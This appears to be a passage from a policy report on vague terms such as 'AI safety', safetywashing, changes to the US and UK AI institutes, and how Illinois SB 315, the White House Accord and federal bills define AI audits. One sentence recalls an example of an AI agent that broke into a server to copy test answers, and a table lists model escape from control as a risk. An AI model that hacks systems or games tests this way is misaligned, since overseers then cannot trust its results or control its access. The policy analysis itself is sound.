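Companies, like officials, can decide what a vague label means. They have been accused of "safetywashing", or presenting an ordinary improvement in a model as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested how easily this could happen by comparing dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. On many safety benchmarks, more capable models scored better, as did models trained with more computing power.

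A safety benchmark might check whether a model repeats common medical myths. If a company trained a larger model for commercial reasons, the new model would probably score better because it knows more medicine. The company could then announce an improvement in safety without having done any safety work.

The company might reasonably reply that its model is safer. Fewer people will be poisoned if a chatbot gives the right dose, and any reduction in harm counts as safety under the broad meaning of "AI safety" that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend. But someone who had given the company a grant for safety research could fairly complain that the improvement would have happened anyway.

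*Safetywashing* proposes narrowing "AI safety" in machine learning research to clearly stated research goals whose progress can be empirically separated from general gains in capability. Neither camp's work would qualify automatically. Work on bias would qualify if models don't become fairer simply by becoming more capable, and work on a catastrophic risk wouldn't qualify if making models bigger solved the problem on its own.

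The 2024 result also covers only the models and benchmarks of that time. Developers have since released far more capable systems, so the correlations may have changed. A correlation across models doesn't show that capability caused the better safety scores, because the companies with the most computing power may have also spent the most on safety training. For dangerous capabilities the relationship is reversed, since a model that knows more chemistry is usually a bigger worry.

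Something similar happened in business with "total quality management", originally a set of demanding statistical methods for improving a company's work. Jarzabkowski and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Zbaracki in which people used the term so loosely that they could claim success based on one project while overlooking five failures. They later stopped using the term to include the statistics, which were the difficult part. An AI company would be doing much the same thing if it published one good safety result and withheld five bad ones.

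### Conversion

Officials control the institution as well as the word, so they can go further than companies and convert the institution to new purposes. Political scientists distinguish conversion from *layering*, in which officials add new tasks to the old ones, and from *drift*, in which the rules stay the same while circumstances change.

The institutes' history includes both layering and conversion. When the British institute acquired a team to study crime, that was mostly layering. When Lutnick told American testers to help the country compete with its rivals, that was closer to conversion. California's SB 53 could suffer from drift, because it applies only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less, the law will apply to fewer of the models it was meant to cover, even if its text stays the same.

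People often notice conversion late. In the introduction to a 2005 book about rich countries' economic institutions, Streeck and Thelen criticised other scholars for understating how much those institutions were changing, or for treating every change as a small adjustment that kept the old system going. Brad Carson likewise saw continuity in June 2025, when he said the renamed US institute continued the old one's core mission.

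Each step at the US institute looked fairly small, from the new wording of the consortium agreement to the halt in most reports on individual models. The institute still did "evaluation" after every step, so a supporter who checked only for that word would have seen no reason to object.

A new name does not always mean a change of position. When the institute became CAISSI in autumn 2026, it kept the same six functions.

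Calling a change "conversion" doesn't explain it, either. Beland and Powell, who study social policy, report the criticism that this and related concepts often describe gradual change without showing why it happened. The US institute's broad mandate made conversion easy, but a full explanation also needs a motive, such as a new president's dislike of his predecessor's AI policy, and a reason not to close the institute, such as a technical staff worth keeping.

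If a broad mandate makes it easier for officials to convert an institution to new purposes, precise duties should make it harder. New York City's hiring law offers a little evidence for this. The city's rules set out how to calculate the impact ratio, so nobody could pass off a test for political slant as the required audit. But the city has barely enforced the law, so the precise wording has not made employers carry out the audit.

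### Did ambiguity save the institutes?

The best evidence that ambiguity helps is that both institutes still exist. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back, in January 2025, but the institute that had grown out of it survived and signed agreements with more developers. The British institute outlasted a change of governing party and the break-up of its department. An institute named for bias audits would probably not have lasted long under Trump, and one named for preventing AI takeover might have struggled too.

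The word "safety" probably didn't save the institutes, though, since both governments dropped it from the names and kept the institutes going under "security", "standards" and "innovation". In Washington, "safety" had stopped working as a shared word once an influential camp heard it as a threat.

The institutes may also have survived more because of the tests they ran than because of the words used to describe them. Before the renamings, both had worked mainly on cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Catastrophic risk researchers and national security officials both wanted those tests, whatever they called them. In the invented example, cyber and bio were the two tests on every list. If so, the institutes survived because two powerful camps agreed about part of the work, and a precise mandate for that part might have survived just as well.

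Other explanations are at least as plausible. Closing the US institute would have saved very little money, and some of the companies whose models it tests defended it. Two institutes in allied countries are too few to tell these explanations apart, especially without comparing them to a similar body that had a precise mandate from the start.

The fairness camp bore most of the losses, although it had gained little from the old mandates in practice. Catastrophic risk researchers kept their tests in both countries but lost most of the public reports in the United States.

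Fairness groups may still have been right to support the institutes. Both governments would probably have founded them anyway, and even a small chance of bias tests was worth something. A fairness group that wanted a firm promise had the best chance of getting one while the other camps still needed its signature. The coalition of October 2024 used that time to ask Congress for a permanent institute. Eight months later Lutnick rewrote the institute's duties, and no statute prevented this. A statute might not have helped the fairness camp much. If Congress had simply told the institute to test the "resilience" of AI systems, Lutnick could have complied by ordering more tests of DeepSeek and none for bias.

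## How can a law or mandate fix what its words require?

A legislature that requires an "evaluation" or "audit" can stop officials and companies from swapping one kind of test for another, but it must also specify which harm the test is for, who gets the result and what they have to do about it. In 2026 Illinois passed a law that makes the largest AI developers hire outside auditors, and six companies voluntarily made a similar promise at the White House. In both cases the company picks its own auditor and writes much of the standard, but only the Illinois law includes a schedule, a public report and fines.

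### What a drafter can write down

Most of the examples in the table come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It closely resembles the California and New York laws on safety plans and incidents, but adds audits. The example of a duty to act comes from the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, as summarised in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

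| Device | Example | What it blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | Illinois: a "catastrophic risk" could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Giving the word a new sense, as when "bias" came to mean political slant |
| List of risks | Illinois: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without human oversight; escape from control | Testing for some other harm |
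| Named test or formula | New York City's impact ratio for hiring software | Substituting an easier test |
| Threshold | Illinois: training with more than 10^26 operations, and revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Deciding that an awkward case isn't "advanced" or "large" |
| Named recipient | Illinois: incident reports go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general | Burying a result, or showing it only to a friendly office |
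| Duty to act | FRONTIER Act: an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce secretary within 72 hours | Running the test and ignoring the result |
| Protected funding | Illinois: large developers pay the cost of administering the act | Keeping the duty but cutting the money |
| Procedure for amendment | Illinois: the agency recommends updates every year from 2029, and the legislature decides | Changing the duty by letter or press statement |

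How easily a list can be changed later depends partly on the words that introduce it. Illinois legislators introduced their list of risks with "any of the following", so adding or replacing a risk requires a new law. By contrast, the word "likely" in the British plans of 2023 left a later minister free to drop bias from the list.

A closed list also excludes harms that some camps care about. A model that unfairly rejected a million women's job applications would pose no catastrophic risk under the Illinois act, because nothing on the list covers discrimination. Fairness advocates can at least see this in the text and ask for a separate law.

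Illinois set a threshold for who must comply but left each developer to decide how much risk is too much. The funding clause also has a gap. The emergency agency estimates its own costs, so a director who disliked the act could give a low estimate.

Detailed drafting also creates more opportunities for mistakes. The act keeps employees' reports "made under Section 30" out of public records, but Section 30 doesn't mention such reports. The whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A judge would probably work out what the legislators meant.

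### Two meanings of "audit"

Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four "layers": internal controls on each company's models, an internal team to check those controls, an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and an independent committee of the board.

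| | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer, but neither may have a financial interest in the other | The company |
| How often? | Every year from 2028 | No schedule |
| Against what standard? | The act's duties, which include following the developer's own safety plan | Whether the controls are "operating as intended" |
| What can the auditor see? | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | Not specified |
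| Who sees the result? | The public and state officials get a redacted report | The board committee |
| What follows from failure? | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | The committee ensures that the company fixes the problem |

Under the Illinois act, developers can't make an auditor's fee depend on the findings. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient, and the act doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict one. The Accord's signatories agreed to "partner with" an auditor, wording that fits poorly with the idea that the auditor should be independent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves.

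Both kinds of audit mainly compare what a company does with its own plans. Suppose a developer's safety plan promises to ask each new model 20 questions about viruses before release. If the auditor confirms that staff asked all 20, the developer passes, even if a competent biologist would have asked 2,000. Checking whether something is "operating as intended" has the same weakness, because the company decides what is intended.

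Illinois auditors must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail and follow "generally accepted auditing standards". That phrase comes from accounting, where auditors have had decades to agree on what it requires. AI auditors have no equivalent rulebook yet. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* criticizes the act for leaving open who will do the work. It also says the act is the first by any American government to require an outsider to check an AI company's safety claims. New York City's bias audits of hiring tools came earlier, although that duty falls on employers. Whether the Illinois act is the first therefore depends partly on whether bias counts as a safety issue.

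The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor may read the unredacted documents, though the developer can forbid copying and make the auditor read them on the developer's premises. State officials have no clear right to the full report. They can ask for access only "with redactions". Yet the act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so its drafters evidently thought officials might get one.

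A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own safety plan risks a fine, which only the attorney general can seek. The maximum first fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The act doesn't make the developer follow the auditor's recommendations or withdraw a model. The Accord goes further, because its board committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes whatever the auditor finds, but it has no penalty if the committee does nothing.

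A signatory could still face legal trouble indirectly. Arnold & Porter warn that regulators or private parties might treat a broken commitment as a deceptive practice, and that the SEC might act if a public company misled investors. Customers could write the four layers into contracts, and courts might come to treat them as reasonable care even for companies that didn't sign. All of this depends on somebody suing or negotiating, and a vague promise is harder to enforce than a precise one.

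The Accord covers hacking by AI models better than the Illinois act does. Signatories agreed to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and this commitment applies even if nobody dies. The earlier example of an agent that broke into a server to copy test answers would clearly be a failure under the Accord, but it probably wouldn't be a critical safety incident under the Illinois act.

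### Putting the US institute in statute

No statute sets out the US institute's duties, so Lutnick could rewrite them in a press statement. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) has advanced furthest of the bills that would change this. Representative Jay Obernolte and four colleagues introduced it on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later.

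Obernolte argued at a hearing that it was "unhealthy" for every administration to set up a new agency and that the institute needed a "long-term mission", MeriTalk reported. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also supported a statute. The bill would write the institute into law, keep it within NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, a legal name that Trump couldn't then change by executive order.

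The content of the mandate is less settled. PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act*, a summary of the bill, lists measuring AI risks, evaluating frontier models and promoting standards for security and robustness as tasks for the institute. The evaluations would be voluntary and confidential, and the bill would shield what companies share from public disclosure and regulatory use. The institute could therefore do everything on the list without testing for discrimination or resuming the public reports on individual models that officials mostly halted in 2026.

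The bill wouldn't guarantee funding either. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) says it would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum Congress appropriated for 2026, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the institute can hire.

In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Cybersecurity Dive explains that it would put the institute in charge of certifying private auditors, who would report to it on whether developers followed the law. This would fix the institute's role much more firmly. But the Commerce secretary would appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). An official who appoints a director can usually dismiss one, so the next director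 could also lose the job within four days.

They introduced a narrower version in July as the FRONTIER Act. Its licensed auditors would check whether a company follows its own plan, and would also judge whether a very large developer's measures "achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". They could see that developer's unredacted records at any time. The developer with 20 questions about viruses could fail this audit. But "acceptable" is also open to interpretation, and the auditor or the official who issues the licence would have to decide what it means.

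The duty to act is also limited. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an auditor must refer an imminent danger to the Commerce secretary, who must consider suspending or restricting the model but doesn't have to do either.

To guard against weaker federal audits, Illinois lets a developer comply with its act by following a federal rule only if the rule's audits and incident reports are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The Accord wouldn't qualify, because its four layers don't include a duty to report incidents. Congress could still override the state's audit requirement altogether.

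Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the form of the Democrats' AI legislation is still unclear.

### A neutral way to assign auditors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and assign them to developers, so that an auditor would no longer have to please a developer to get its next job. Companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the audits.

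Some supporters of supervised private auditing compare AI with other industries. Drug companies can't certify their own drugs, and accountants who audit public companies answer to a board under government oversight. These supporters prefer private auditors to direct government testing partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise.

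The clearinghouse would specify who is qualified, who assigns the work and how auditors are paid. It wouldn't by itself determine which harms to test for or what happens to a model that fails. It could accredit both bias auditors and biosecurity testers, which might attract both camps, but someone would have to decide how many of each to send. Because the fees are voluntary, a developer that expected a bad result might stay out unless a law or a large customer required it to join.

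### What precision costs

SB 315 spelled out its definitions and audit rules and still passed the Illinois Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. This is some evidence against the argument, made by defenders of vague terms, that vagueness helps coalitions form and a precise bill gives each camp a clearer reason to leave. But the legislators were precise about matters that few people involved disputed, such as whether 50 deaths would be a catastrophe. They left developers to decide the harder question of how much risk is acceptable.

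Members of Congress were openly cautious. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million in an amendment, then withdrew it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the right figure might be even higher, but he didn't want to endanger the bill. At the same meeting, Representative Luz Rivas said the majority had threatened to pull a bill on measuring data centres' energy and water use if she offered an amendment about the effects on nearby communities. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the Great American AI Act.

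One reply is that a camp willing to leave over the list of tests would probably leave later anyway. This reply is less persuasive to the other camps, because by then the institute may already have its building and budget.

Precise terms can also go out of date. Illinois's law counts the computing used for later training as well as the original run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by keeping the original run small. But if the threshold becomes too high, as California's might, Illinois's emergency agency can only recommend a lower one, which the legislature would have to enact.

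A drafter can reduce this problem by fixing the purpose in the statute and letting officials update the tests. Suppose Congress required the institute to test each year whether frontier models help novices make biological weapons, and to publish a summary. Staff could use a laboratory trial one year and a better method the next, but they couldn't replace that work with counting Chinese talking points. Congress could also require them to explain each change publicly and run the old and new tests side by side once. Outsiders would then notice if models that failed the old test passed the new one.

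Somebody still has to judge whether the new test serves the same purpose. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so a judge who knows little about virology might make that judgment. It may also be hard to find anyone with standing to sue over a poor test.

The most serious objection to audits like those in Illinois is that a developer can pass by promising little. Auditors who judge whether the promise is good enough, as in the FRONTIER Act, would catch this, but a government that licenses the auditors gains some influence over what they find acceptable. Legislators could limit this influence by requiring a few named tests as a minimum and making auditors publish reasons for the rest of their judgement. A company could still prepare for the named tests and neglect everything else.

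### Questions for the next proposal

The same few questions apply to any proposal that promises safety, security, evaluation or transparency. The answers below are for the review required by the American AI Security Act, a House bill introduced on 10 November 2026, and rely on the description in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

- Which harms does it cover? Serious cyber threats and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but not bias or political slant.
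- Which systems? "Covered" foundation models, under rules that the Commerce Department would write.
- Who does the work? The National Security Agency (NSA), so the developer can't shop for a friendly reviewer.
- What counts as a bad result? Largely whatever the NSA decides needs fixing.
- Who sees it? The NSA gets the model, the developer's safety tests and its release plans. An intelligence agency is unlikely to publish much of what it finds.
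- What has to happen next? The developer generally has to follow the NSA's recommendations before release.
- How could the duty lapse without a change in the law? The NSA has 30 days, and can take 30 more. If the government misses the deadline, the developer may release the model anyway.

The bill is unusually specific about harms, reviewers and consequences, but its deadline makes all three depend on staffing. An administration that disliked the law could understaff the review, and developers could then release their models without a finished evaluation.
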